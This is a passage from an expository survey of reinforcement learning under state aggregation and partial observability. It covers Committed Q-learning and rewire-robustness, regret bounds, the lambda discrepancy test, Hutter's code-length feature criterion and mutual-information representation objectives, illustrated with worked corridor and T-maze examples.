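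Whether the greedy policy for the final estimates is the best reactive policy then depends on the environment. The weakest sufficient condition is *π-rewire-robustness*, where π is the policy the agent explores with. It is defined using a modified environment in which each feature's entrances are all replaced by their average under π. The condition holds if every reactive policy that is optimal in the modified environment is also optimal in the original. The next table compares it with the other sufficient conditions.

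| Condition | What it requires | An environment that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| $q_\star$-realizability | All states in a feature have the same optimal action values | Two identical rooms with the same label |
| Generalised rewire-robustness | The best policy doesn't depend on where in a feature the agent arrives | The corridor with −1 on the left |
| Quasi-Markov | The agent always enters a feature with the same distribution over its states | The corridor with −1 or +1 on the left |
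| Rewire-robustness | The best policy survives any rearrangement of the existing entrances | The example with states a to e |
| π-rewire-robustness | The best policy survives averaging the entrances under the exploring policy | The corridor with a recognisable last state and +1 on the left, with equal exploration |

Realizability implies generalised rewire-robustness, which implies rewire-robustness. A quasi-Markov environment is also rewire-robust, because its only rewiring is itself. Rewire-robustness implies π-rewire-robustness, which makes the greedy policy optimal. If the greedy policy is unique, it is optimal if and only if π-rewire-robustness holds.

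The agent's hidden position links one update to the next, so the errors in its updates are correlated and the classic convergence proofs for Q-learning don't apply. Eberhard and colleagues handle this correlation with a theorem from Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), and show that the final estimates are the optimal values of the smaller environment built from the averaged entrances. That environment comes from a quasi-Markov rewiring, so the greedy policy is optimal in the rewiring by the Entrance Value Lemma, and robustness extends this result to the original environment.

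Strictly, the corridor violates the assumption about ending episodes if "always left" and "always right" are both options, because an agent that goes right at the start and left in the corridor would walk back and forth forever. This seems to be a technicality, since the agent loses 1 each time round the loop and soon breaks out of it by exploring. Giving every option a small chance of the opposite action would satisfy the assumption. The experiment also falls slightly outside the theorem because its exploring policy changed during training, while the theorem assumes a fixed one.

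In practice, a designer can't tell from the agent's data whether rewire-robustness holds, because the definition refers to the states behind each feature and to entrances the agent might never have used. A designer with a simulator could test a few rewirings, but without one they have to argue for the condition from knowledge of the environment.

### Earlier guarantees for grouped states

Before this theorem, proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy under state aggregation relied on $q_\star$-realizability, as in the 2018 proof by Majeed and Hutter that Eberhard and colleagues cite. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains why this condition is enough even when the features are not Markov. The update an agent should make may depend on its whole history, but under realizability all these updates have the same fixed point, so the estimates still converge to it.

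The same work also calls the condition necessary, because a table with one entry per feature and action can't otherwise hold the optimal action values. The corridor doesn't contradict this, because its states have different optimal values and Committed Q-learning just finds one number per feature that leads to the right policy, without recovering those values.

Other results prove convergence without realizability but do not establish whether the limit is useful. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) points out this gap in an early proof for agents that treat their observations as states. It also describes a newer result for agents that use a window of recent measurements as their feature, where the limit is close to optimal if the influence of older information fades quickly enough.

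*Conditions on Features for Temporal Difference-Like Methods to Converge* (Hutter, Yang-Zhao and Majeed, 2019) calls aggregation a "safe choice" of features, but this claim needs a similar qualification. The paper proves that a broad class of methods, including bootstrapping and Bellman residual minimisation, can converge to wrong values for most kinds of features, even if the features can represent the true values exactly. State aggregation avoids this problem if the agent visits every group. But this result assumes that the features can represent the true values, so it doesn't cover the corridor.

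Performance bounds relax the requirement of equal values. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest possible value of the largest error when each feature gets one number. In a five-state corridor $\varepsilon$ is 2, since an estimate of 3 is wrong by 2 at both ends. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, studied continuing tasks with a discount factor $\gamma$ and compared two ways of weighting the states within a feature. With weights fixed in advance, the regret satisfies

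$$(1-\gamma)\times\text{regret} \le \frac{4\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon.$$

If the weights instead match the long-run distribution of the greedy policy that results from them, the average regret over that distribution satisfies

$$(1-\gamma)\times\text{regret} \le 2\gamma\,\varepsilon.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ turns a discounted total into a loss per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bounds are 396$\varepsilon$ and about 2$\varepsilon$.

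Van Roy shows with an example that the larger bound is not overly pessimistic. In state 1, the agent can stay with a reward of 0. In state 2, it can move to state 1 with a reward of 0 or stay with a negative reward. Of the many other states, the odd-numbered ones give a reward of −2 and lead to state 1, while the even-numbered ones give a reward of 2 and lead to state 2. The agent sees only whether its state is odd or even.

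With equal weights, states other than 1 and 2 dominate both averages. The agent estimates that an odd state loses 2 units of reward at every step forever, a discounted total of about 200, and that an even state gains as much. In state 2 it therefore prefers to stay even if staying carries a penalty of up to about 396 per step, although leaving carries none. With weights from the long-run distribution, states 1 and 2 get almost all the weight because the agent spends nearly all its time there. Both estimates are then close to 0, and the agent leaves. As in the corridor, averaging over the wrong mix of states makes a choice with little or no penalty look much worse than it is.

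The better weights are circular, since they depend on the policy that the estimates produce. Van Roy notes that a solution may not exist, and that no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one for a broad class of problems. Temporal-difference learning reaches such a solution if it converges, hence the title of Van Roy's paper, *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*. Eberhard and colleagues cite Bertsekas, who wrote in 2011 that it was unclear whether choosing the weights this way had any practical advantage. They believe Van Roy's is the only earlier study with the same kind of weights as theirs. In a quasi-Markov environment, however, the weights within a feature depend only on the option the agent uses there, not on its whole policy, which removes much of the circularity.

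Abel studies the design of the features, analysing four classes of approximate abstraction, which group states that are similar but not identical. He bounds how much return an agent loses by solving the smaller problem and using its policy in the original one. Like Van Roy's bounds, these are most useful if the states in a group are similar. They are of little use in the corridor, where the values in one feature differ by up to $k-1$ and Committed Q-learning still finds the best policy.

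Bertsekas argues that an aggregation method's poor performance is easy to diagnose: the groups are too coarse, and the designer should add more groups or improve the features. Splitting the corridor into its separate states would fix every failure described there. But the coarse grouping already supports the best policy, and a different learning rule would make the extra estimates unnecessary.

### Limits of the repair

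The bounds of Van Roy and Abel degrade gradually, which is one advantage over the theorem of Eberhard and colleagues. If the values within a feature differ slightly more, the guaranteed performance is slightly worse. Rewire-robustness either holds or fails, and Eberhard and colleagues leave open what an approximate version would look like. If a single rare rewiring changes an environment's best policy by a tiny amount, the theorem gives no guarantee for that environment, even if the agent would lose almost nothing.

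The theorem also covers only finite tasks that end and in which the state fully determines the observation. A sensor that sometimes reported the wrong feature would make the agent draw a new option even though its surroundings hadn't changed. Eberhard and colleagues expect the analysis to carry over, with minor changes, to discounted tasks that never end, but they are less sure about tasks in which the agent maximises its average reward per step.

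The agent is also restricted to a finite set of options, so it can only find the best policy that the set allows. Eberhard and colleagues don't know how large the set usually needs to be. They cite a 2012 result that finding the best distribution over actions is NP-hard in general. They also suggest options that change over time, such as "right for three steps, then left", since the agent already commits to one option for its entire stay in a feature.

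Finally, the guarantee applies in the limit of endless training, with a separate estimate for each feature and option. It gives no rate of convergence and doesn't cover neural networks, whose features rarely stay exactly the same from one step to the next. With such features, a committed agent that draws again whenever its feature changes would draw at almost every step, as ordinary Q-learning does.

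## Telling a bad loss from a bad grouping of states

When an agent with coarse features chooses badly, the loss is only one possible cause. The features may leave out something the agent needs, and then changing the loss may have no effect on the return. Five questions, asked in order, help separate the causes.

| Question | Environment where the answer means trouble | What can help |
|---|---|---|
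| Is the best reactive policy good enough? | The T-maze, where the agent has to guess at the junction | Memory or finer features |
| Does the best reactive policy have to be random? | A short corridor with switched actions | A policy that can mix actions |
| Can one value per feature make the greedy policy the best one? | The four-state environment where a shared feature needs a value both above and below 0 | Finer features, or scoring actions by whole returns |
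| Does the loss select such values? | The corridor with +1 at the left exit | A different loss |
| Does the answer change with the policy that gathers the data? | Young and Sutton's example with two fixed points | Different exploration |

It makes sense to test the grouping of states before the loss, because if every reactive policy is poor, a loss that leads to the best one achieves little. If the best reactive policy has to randomize its actions, an ordinary greedy agent can't follow it, whatever values it learns.

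### When only memory helps

In the T-maze, the agent starts on a square that is blue or red with equal chance. It then walks down a corridor to a junction, where the colour of the first square determines which turn leads to the reward. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which all the corridor states look alike and the junction looks the same whichever turn is correct.

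Suppose the correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. A reactive policy has no access to the colour at the junction, so it earns ½ on average whether it always turns up, always turns down or mixes the two. An agent that remembers one bit, the colour, earns 1. Every reactive policy that reaches the junction has zero regret, because regret is measured only against other reactive policies. A designer who checked only regret would not notice that the policy earns half the available reward.

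The fix is to include the first observation in the feature. This also makes the T-maze rewire-robust, as Eberhard and colleagues point out, so Committed Q-learning finds the best policy.

In some environments, the agent needs to know only the current time step. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) describes an endless row of cells in which the agent sees only a coarse label. In cells 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, one action earns 1 and moves the agent to the next cell, and in all other cells the other action does this. The wrong action costs 1 and sends the agent back to cell 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that works out its position from its past actions earns 10, while the best deterministic reactive policy earns 4.02 by repeating a cycle of two gains and a loss.

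Sinha and colleagues then searched all deterministic policies that repeat with a fixed period, so that the action can depend on the time step as well as the feature. The best policy with period 3 earns 7.48, and the best with period 9 earns 9.61. A longer period isn't always better: period 4 gives only 6.18, because a policy that repeats every three steps usually doesn't repeat every four. Knowing the time step wouldn't help in the T-maze, because the correct turn varies between episodes and only the first square reveals it.

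### When the best policy has to be random

Sutton and Barto's short corridor with switched actions has three states in a row, followed by a goal. All three states share one feature, and every step gives a reward of -1.

| State | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Moves to 2 | Stays in 1 |
| 2 | Moves to 1 | Moves to 3 |
| 3 | Reaches the goal | Moves to 2 |

An agent that could identify the states would go right, left, right and earn −3. A reactive agent can choose only the probability $p$ of going right. If it always goes right, it moves between states 1 and 2 forever, and if it always goes left, it never leaves state 1.

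For values of $p$ in between, the Bellman equations are

$$V_1 = -1 + (1-p)V_1 + pV_2,$$
$$V_2 = -1 + pV_1 + (1-p)V_3,$$
$$V_3 = -1 + (1-p)V_2.$$

The first equation gives $V_1 = V_2 - 1/p$. Substituting this and the third equation into the second gives $p(1-p)V_2 = -(3-p)$. The return from the start is therefore

$$V_1 = -\frac{3-p}{p(1-p)} - \frac1p = -\frac{2(2-p)}{p(1-p)}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p^2 - 4p + 2 = 0$, so the best probability is $2 - \sqrt2$, or about 0.59.

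| Probability of right | Return |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −82.1 |
| 0.5 | −12 |
| 0.59 | −11.7 |
| 0.7 | −12.4 |
| 0.95 | −44.2 |

An agent that takes its preferred action except on one step in ten, when it picks either action at random, can follow only two policies, shown in the rows for 0.05 and 0.95. Its value estimates only determine which of the two it follows. A better loss could improve its return from −82 to −44, but no loss could bring it near −11.7.

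The agent can't determine the right mixture from action values either. At the best probability, the average return is about −10.1 after going either right or left. The two averages must be equal, because otherwise a small shift towards the better action would raise the return. Equal values are compatible with any mixture, so the agent can't use them to choose 0.59 over 0.95. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Muesli* with another small environment whose states all share one feature. The best policy there goes up with probability 5/8, and both actions have a value of ¼. They conclude that an agent should store its policy separately rather than derive it from action values alone.

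The arbitrarily large gap that Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved appears in discounted tasks as well as in tasks like the switched corridor, where deterministic policies never finish. Suppose two states, X and Y, have the same feature. In X, action A gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to Y, while action B gives $-R$ and leaves it in X. In Y, the actions have the opposite roles. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that starts in X and always takes A receives $R$ once and then $-R$ at every step, for a discounted total of $R - 9R = -8R$. Always taking B is worse. Choosing each action by a coin toss gives 0 on average, so the gap is $8R$, which grows without limit as $R$ does.

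How much randomness an agent may need depends on how many states share a feature. Montúfar and Rauh (2017), in *Geometry of Policy Improvement*, prove that if at most $k$ states can produce an observation, some best reactive policy mixes at most $k$ actions when it sees that observation. Their proof starts from any policy and looks for changes that don't lower the value of any hidden state. This puts $k$ linear conditions on the action probabilities, and some distribution over at most $k$ actions always satisfies them. In one of their examples, two states share an observation, three actions are available, and the best policy must mix two of them, so the bound can be exact.

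A policy therefore never needs to choose randomly when the feature identifies the state. The bound can only rule out a need for randomness, though, because a single action can also be best across many states that share a feature. In the corridor of Eberhard and colleagues, one feature can cover a hundred states and always going right is still best.

A greedy agent can avoid the problem if it chooses among predefined mixtures of actions, as Committed Q-learning does with its options. In the switched corridor, suppose the options are to go right with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The best option, 0.5, earns −12, only about a third of a point below the optimum.

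### Searching for the best reactive policy

All of these answers depend on knowing the best reactive policy, which is easy to find in a three-state corridor. In a larger environment, trying every deterministic reactive policy means evaluating $m^n$ policies, where $m$ is the number of actions and $n$ is the number of features. Ten features and two actions give 1,024 policies, which a computer can evaluate almost instantly. Thirty features and four actions give about $10^{18}$, which would take over 36,000 years at a million evaluations per second.

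Littman proved that the problem is NP-complete, so cleverer methods probably can't avoid this growth in every case, although a particular environment may still be easy. Evaluating a given policy is easy because it only requires solving a set of linear equations like those above.

If a partial search finds a reactive policy that beats the trained agent, the features can support a better return than the agent achieves, and the designer should look at the loss or the training method. Random search found such a policy in the Tetris results that Bertsekas describes. If the search finds nothing better, the result is inconclusive, because the search may have missed the best policy.

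The hardness result also makes it difficult to find out how common these failures are, because a researcher would need to know the best reactive policy in each of a representative sample of environments. The corridor alone disproves the claim that minimising the value error leads to the best reactive policy whenever some choice of one value per feature would. Young and Sutton present their examples as a way to narrow down which guarantees are possible, but none of these examples shows how often the failure occurs.

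These failures don't depend on exact reward values. In the corridor, minimising the value error leads to the wrong choice over a range of left rewards, and in Young and Sutton's worst case, the agent stays on the worse path after small changes to any of the rewards. However, this doesn't show that real tasks have the same structure.

### From the policy to the values

Once the designer has a target policy, they can check relatively easily whether one value per feature can produce it. Each choice the agent must make gives an inequality between two look-ahead scores. For a fixed set of training data, these scores are linear in the feature values, so standard software can solve thousands of these inequalities at once.

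In the five-state corridor with +1 on the left, for instance, the agent prefers left at the start only if $-1 + v_c < 1$. In the four-state environment from Eberhard and colleagues, the inequalities contradict each other if the recognisable state b keeps its correct value of 0, so the problem is the grouping.

The next step is to see whether the loss selects a value in the permitted range. In the corridor, the Bellman risk does, but the value error and the Bellman error don't. In Young and Sutton's worst case, the agent needs a higher estimate for C and D than for B and E. Estimates of 2 and 0 would be enough, so the grouping allows the best policy. But the value error always puts B and E higher by 1. Bootstrapping does no better. If $p$ is the probability of going right, a short calculation gives

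$$v_{BE} - v_{CD} = 1 + \frac{3p(1-p)}{1-p+p^2},$$

which is never less than 1. Changing from the value error to the Bellman risk repairs the corridor but not this example.

Minimizing the same loss can also give suitable values with one set of data and unsuitable ones with another. In Young and Sutton's example with two fixed points, the outcome depends on the starting policy. Sinha and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions on exploration and step sizes, Q-learning's estimates converge even if the features aren't Markov, but the limit depends on the policy used for exploration. A designer should therefore repeat the check with data from several policies.

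### The lambda discrepancy

These checks require a known environment, or at least a good simulator. Allen and colleagues propose a test that an agent can run on its own observations. It compares bootstrapped estimates with Monte Carlo averages. The two agree if the features are Markov but may differ if they aren't.

TD(λ) is a family of methods between these two. An agent can add up the rewards of the next $n$ steps and then add its estimate for the situation it has reached. TD(λ) averages the results over all values of $n$, giving the $n$-step version weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary one-step bootstrapping, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo estimation, which waits until the episode ends.

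The *lambda discrepancy* is the size of the difference between the action values that two settings of λ produce. In the form that an agent can estimate from experience, it is

$$\Lambda = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\bigl(Q^{\lambda_1}(z,u) - Q^{\lambda_2}(z,u)\bigr)^2\Bigr]},$$

where the average is over the features $z$ and actions $u$ that occur under the policy $\pi$. The formula contains no hidden states, so it avoids the learnability problem of the Bellman error.

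Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero under every policy if each observation can come from only one state. They also prove that if any policy gives a non-zero discrepancy, almost all policies do, meaning that a randomly drawn policy has zero probability of being an exception. The proof relies on the difference being an analytic function of the policy, a type of smooth function that is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere.

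In the remaining environments, the discrepancy is zero under every policy even though the agent needs memory. Their example is Parity Check, in which the agent sees two colours in succession, first red or blue and then pink or cyan, and must choose up or down at a junction. Up is correct if the colours belong to the same family, red with pink or blue with cyan. Neither colour alone helps predict the right choice, so the expected return is zero at every observation and both methods estimate it correctly.

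Allen and colleagues found that almost any randomly chosen one-bit memory makes a discrepancy appear in Parity Check. Such a memory carries forward some information about the first colour, which breaks the symmetry. They also report that slightly changing the environment's parameters produces a discrepancy in the examples they found with this defect, and they regard such cases as rare.

### Applying the test to the small environments

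The theorems concern whether the features are Markov, not whether the agent can act well using them. The table applies the test to the environments discussed so far. Except for Parity Check, the entries are arithmetic, not results reported by Allen and colleagues. They use undiscounted returns and count only actions that the policy takes.

| Environment | Policy that gathers the data | Bootstrapped estimate | Monte Carlo estimate | Can a reactive policy do as well as one with memory? |
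|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel robot | Always goes on | 4 for Outside | 4.67 for Outside | Yes |
| Corridor with $k$ states | Always goes right | 1 for the corridor | $(k+1)/2$ for the corridor | Yes |
| T-maze | Turns up with probability ⅔ | ½ after either colour | ⅔ after one colour, ⅓ after the other | No |
| T-maze | Turns up with probability ½ | ½ everywhere | ½ everywhere | No |
| Young and Sutton's worst case | Always left or always right | Exact on the visited path | Exact on the visited path | Yes |
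| Young and Sutton's worst case | Left or right with equal chance | 2 for B and E, 0 for C and D | 1.5 for B and E, 0.5 for C and D | Yes |
| Parity Check | Any | 0 everywhere | 0 everywhere | No |

In the corridor, the test correctly detects that the feature is not Markov. With five states, the estimates differ by 2, and the discrepancy is $2\sqrt{5/6}$, or about 1.8. But the agent doesn't need memory, because a reactive policy is already optimal and bootstrapping finds a value that leads to it. A designer who took the result as a sign of missing information would add memory when changing the loss could fix the problem.

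The size of the discrepancy between the estimates also doesn't reliably indicate the need for memory. Dividing the five-state corridor's rewards by 5, so that the largest is 1, reduces the discrepancy to 0.4. This is still more than twice the discrepancy of ⅙ in the T-maze, where memory doubles the return.

Young and Sutton's worst case has the opposite problem. For an agent that goes right with probability $p$, the bootstrapped and Monte Carlo estimates for B and E differ by

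$$\frac{3p^2(1-p)}{1-p+p^2},$$

which is zero only if $p$ is 0 or 1. These two policies are among the rare exceptions that the theorem allows. A randomly drawn policy would almost certainly miss them, but a greedy agent always follows a deterministic policy and ends up at $p = 0$, the worst policy in this environment, where the test shows nothing. A little exploration reveals only a little: if the agent goes right in one episode out of twenty, the gaps are about 0.01 for B and E and 0.14 for C and D, compared with 0.5 for both at equal exploration. It is therefore better to run the test on data from a policy that mixes its actions well than on data from the finished agent.

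When the two estimates differ, the test doesn't show which to use. Hessel and colleagues recommend Monte Carlo or multi-step returns when states share features, because a bootstrapped target relies on a value that mixes several states. In the corridor, however, the bootstrapped value is the one that leads to the right choice. The advice is safer for an agent that scores each action by the return that followed it than for one that averages returns over a feature and uses the average in a look-ahead.

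A more direct check is to compare the greedy actions that the two estimates produce. In the five-state corridor with −1 on the left, both estimates lead the agent right, so the discrepancy between them is harmless. With +1 on the left, they lead it in different directions, so the choice of loss matters. But the estimates can agree and still fail, as in Young and Sutton's worst case with equal exploration, where both lead the agent left.

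### Experiments with learned memory

Allen and colleagues mainly minimise the discrepancy, but they first varied how much the states of a T-maze look alike, using a policy that turns upward two thirds of the time. The discrepancy was zero when the agent could identify every state and rose as more states became indistinguishable. Its size can therefore track how much information about the state is missing from the features, within one environment and under one policy.

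They then tested whether reducing the discrepancy leads to useful memory. For several classic small problems, including the T-maze, they generated random policies and kept the one with the largest discrepancy. They gave the agent a small adjustable memory and changed the memory's parameters to reduce the discrepancy, calculating every gradient exactly from the known environment. Policy-gradient training then achieved higher returns with this memory than without it. The method also worked in Parity Check, where training without memory did no better than choosing at random.

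The Parity Check result is a little surprising, because a memory that stores nothing already has a discrepancy of zero there, the lowest possible, so the loss doesn't distinguish it from a perfect memory. Starting from a random memory evidently still led to useful solutions in these runs.

For larger problems, Allen and colleagues used recurrent neural networks, which carry a summary of past observations from step to step. They trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation, an actor-critic method. The modified agent has two critics with different values of λ and an extra loss term, the average squared difference between the critics' estimates. The researchers compared it to the same recurrent agent with one critic and to an agent without memory, in 30 runs on each of four tasks: the game Battleship, a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, and two sizes of RockSample, in which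 a robot has to remember which rocks it has sampled.

The modified agent learned faster and reached a higher return in all four tasks. In the larger RockSample task, the other agents quickly learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved on that. The second critic alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, because agents with two critics but no extra loss term never came out best when the researchers tuned their settings. On the small classic problems, the ordinary recurrent agent was already close to optimal, so the extra term made little difference.

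These results are good evidence that the discrepancy can help an agent learn what to remember. They support the theory less strongly, because it concerns estimates that have fully converged, while the networks compare estimates that are still changing. Allen and colleagues say that future work should investigate why the method works so well in practice. The experiments also don't measure how often the test raises a false alarm, because memory is important in all four large tasks. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), which cites *Mitigating Partial Observability*, collects test environments in which, as its title indicates, memory can improve performance. Measuring false alarms would require environments like the corridor, in which many states share a feature but the agent needs only a reactive policy.

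## Losses used to learn the features themselves

In most of the examples so far, a designer fixed the features and the loss determined only the values assigned to them. Many agents also learn their features by minimising a second loss. If the features that minimise this second loss merge states that need different actions, no choice of values can give the policy the right action in all of those states.

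### The shortest description of a history

Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a criterion for choosing features automatically. An agent's *history* is the full record of its observations, rewards and actions. A map $\Phi$ turns each history into a label, which Hutter calls a state and which serves as the agent's feature. One map might keep only the latest observation, another the last two. The cost of a map after $n$ steps is

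$$\mathrm{Cost}(\Phi) = \mathrm{CL}(z_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) + \mathrm{CL}(r_{1:n} \mid z_{1:n}, a_{1:n}) + \mathrm{CL}(\Phi),$$

where $z$, $a$ and $r$ are the features, actions and rewards, and CL is the *code length*, the number of bits it takes to write something down efficiently.

The second term measures how well the features predict the rewards, since predictable rewards have a short code. On its own, it would favour a map that gives every history its own label. No label would then occur twice, so the agent could learn nothing from experience. The first term is large for such a map, because a long list of labels with many possible transitions takes many bits to encode. At the other extreme, a map with a single label has a first term of zero, but it hides any pattern in the rewards and so lengthens their code. The third term favours the simpler of two maps that fit the data equally well.

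To calculate the first two terms, Hutter treats the features that follow a given feature and action as independent draws from one distribution, and does the same for the rewards. Writing down $N$ draws from $m$ possible symbols takes about

$$N H + \frac{m-1}{2}\log_2 N$$

bits. The *entropy* $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ is the average number of bits per symbol when symbol $i$ has frequency $p_i$. The second part is the price of recording the frequencies themselves.

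Hutter illustrates the cost with an agent that observes a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, at every step. The reward is twice the previous flip plus the current one, so it is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The table applies his formulas to 1,000 steps and omits the third term, as he does.

| Flips the feature keeps | Bits for features | Bits for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| The last one | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
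| The last two | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| The last three | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

The loss is lowest when the feature keeps the last two flips, which determine the reward completely. Keeping a third flip only adds more frequencies to record. Keeping a single flip saves one bit per step on the rewards but adds one bit per step for the feature, so it is slightly worse than keeping none. The agent has only one action, so this example tests prediction, not control.

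### A blank feature with a lower cost

Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, built an agent on Hutter's criterion and found a simple environment where it behaves badly. (AIXI is an idealised learning agent that no computer can run exactly.) In this environment, the agent sees one of two observations, and the observation changes with probability 0.1 at each step. A change gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, and all other rewards are 0.

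They compared two maps. One records whether the observation has just changed. The other gives every history the same label. Over a long run, the cost of recording frequencies and the map itself becomes negligible per step, which leaves the following costs:

| Map | Bits per step for features | Bits per step for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed or unchanged | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Always the same label | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

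Changes have an entropy of 0.47 bits, which the first map adds to the code length at every step. It shortens the reward code by only 0.03 bits, because rewards are so rare that failing to predict them adds little to the code length. The map with no information therefore has the lower loss.

The failure here is in the features, not the policy. The agent's actions have no effect in this environment, so every policy earns 0.01 per step and has zero regret. The first map doesn't even help the agent forecast rewards, because the chance of a reward at the next step is 1 in 100 whether or not the observation has just changed. The map only explains rewards that arrive together with the change.

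With a small change to the example, which Yang-Zhao and colleagues don't make, the same preference leads to a worse policy. The agent can now press a button or wait. Pressing right after a change earns 1, pressing at any other time earns −1, and waiting earns 0. With the first map, the agent can press only after changes and earn 0.1 per step. With the single label, always pressing would lose 0.8 per step, so its best policy is to wait and earn nothing. If the agent gathers its data by pressing half the time, the first map needs 0.47 bits per step for features and none for rewards, which it predicts perfectly, while the single label needs none for features and 0.23 for rewards. Hutter's criterion therefore selects the single label, and the agent loses the 0.1 per step it could have earned.

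Yang-Zhao and colleagues fix this by dropping the first term, the code for the features, and keeping only the code for the rewards and the penalty for the map. They argue that the code for the features ignores reward and is best seen as a way to keep the model easy to learn. Without it, the informative map does better in both versions, by 0.05 to 0.08 in the original and by 0 to 0.23 in the one with the button.

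Hutter had already suspected that coding the features penalises large maps too heavily. In the same work he gives an alternative that averages over all possible feature sequences and codes only the rewards, with a separate penalty for the number of transition and reward probabilities. He lists whether this is the right criterion as an open problem.

Dropping the first term also lets a map use the latest reward, which is part of the history, as its label. The rewards then need no code, compared with 0.05 bits for the informative map in the original environment. However, the label is useless for choosing actions in the version with the button. Under Hutter's full cost, this map saves nothing, because the features' code would have to carry the same information. A designer who uses the reward-only cost can avoid the problem by leaving the latest reward out of the candidate features.

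Experiments by Yang-Zhao and colleagues give some evidence that features related to reward can be poor guides to action. In their largest test, the agent had to control a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people by vaccinating or quarantining some of them. The agent learned to end epidemics early when its features were selected from 1,489 yes-or-no candidates by a method designed to keep those that predict rare rewards, but its reward fell during training when a standard method was used. Yang-Zhao and colleagues think this was probably because the standard method chose all eight candidates that described recent trends in reward but none that described how fast the infection rate was changing. They did not run the agent with Hutter's full cost, so the experiments don't show how much the dropped term matters in practice.

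### Groupings that preserve the best policy

A loss based on code lengths is one way to search for good features. The next table gives three conditions under which states may share a feature, from strictest to loosest. We can use them to judge whether features are good enough, however the agent finds them.

| States share a feature only if they have the same | Can the features represent the best policy? | Does Q-learning find it? |
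|---|---|---|
| Expected rewards, and chances of moving to each group of states (*bisimulation*) | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal value for each action | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal action | Yes | Not always |

The second condition is the realizability condition that the older convergence proofs for Q-learning assume. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, credit Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) with proving that Q-learning succeeds under this condition and can fail under the third condition.

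Grouping states by their optimal action can fail. Suppose half of all episodes start in state A, where the agent can either take a reward of 1 and stop or move to state B for a reward of 0. The other half start in state C. In B and C, the agent must open one of two boxes. The left box gives a reward of 0 in B and 10 in C, and the right box gives a reward of -1 in both. The left box is better in both states, so a designer who groups states by their optimal action gives B and C the same feature.

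The best policy takes the 1 in A and opens the left box in B and C, for an average return of 5.5. The shared feature allows this policy, but Q-learning doesn't find it. Its estimate for the left box is an average over all visits to B and C. If the agent always moves on from A, half of these visits are to C, so the estimate is 5. If it moves on less often, C makes up more of the visits and the estimate is higher. Moving on from A therefore always seems to be worth at least 5, so the agent moves on and opens an empty box instead of taking the 1.

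The third condition does not limit how much the values may differ, so, as in the corridor, the grouping does not harm choices inside the group but distorts the choice of whether to enter it. Committed Q-learning still succeeds in the corridor, so equal action values are sufficient but not necessary.

### Objectives based on mutual information

Agents that work from images can't check these conditions state by state. A common alternative is to train a network to produce features that carry as much information as possible about some other quantity. The *mutual information* between $X$ and $Y$ is

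$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

the reduction in uncertainty about $X$ that comes from knowing $Y$. Rakelly and colleagues studied three objectives of this kind. They call an objective sufficient if all features that maximise it meet the condition of equal optimal action values, whatever the reward function. In the table, $Z_t$ is the feature at time $t$ and $A_t$ the action.

| Objective | Formula | Sufficient? | What the features can lose |
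|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | $I(Z_{t+1};\, Z_t, A_t)$ | Yes | Unpredictable noise |
| State-only | $I(Z_{t+k};\, Z_t)$ | No | Things that depend entirely on the agent's next action |
| Inverse | $I(A_t;\, Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$ | No | Things the agent can't influence |

The proof for the forward objective first shows that if the current feature and action are as informative as possible about future features, they are also as informative as possible about future rewards, and so about the return. An action's value is the expected return after it, so the feature determines that value as well as the full state does.

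The counterexample for the state-only objective has four states and two actions, which the agent picks at random while gathering data. In two of the states, the forks, one action leads to a rewarded state and the other to an empty state. The action that leads to the reward at one fork leads to the empty state at the other. From the rewarded and the empty state, the agent returns to one of the forks. A random agent has the same chance of reaching each later state from either fork, so merging the forks loses none of the information that the state-only objective measures. The information figures below are calculated from this description.

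| Features | State-only information | Forward information | Share of the optimal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four states separate | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 |
| Forks merged | 1 bit | 1 bit | ½ |

Merging the forks lowers both the entropy of the features and the uncertainty about the next feature by half a bit, so the state-only objective doesn't change. The forward objective includes the action, and when the forks are separate, the action determines exactly where the agent goes next. Merging the forks therefore lowers the forward objective from 2 bits to 1.

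For the inverse objective, Rakelly and colleagues give an environment in which the agent can merge two states and still infer its action from any two successive features. The objective measures only how well the action can be inferred, so the merged features maximise it. But the same action leads to different rewards from the two states, and the best policy with merged features again earns half the optimal return. Adding a term for predicting the immediate reward doesn't help, because the two states have the same reward and differ only in the reward that follows the next action.

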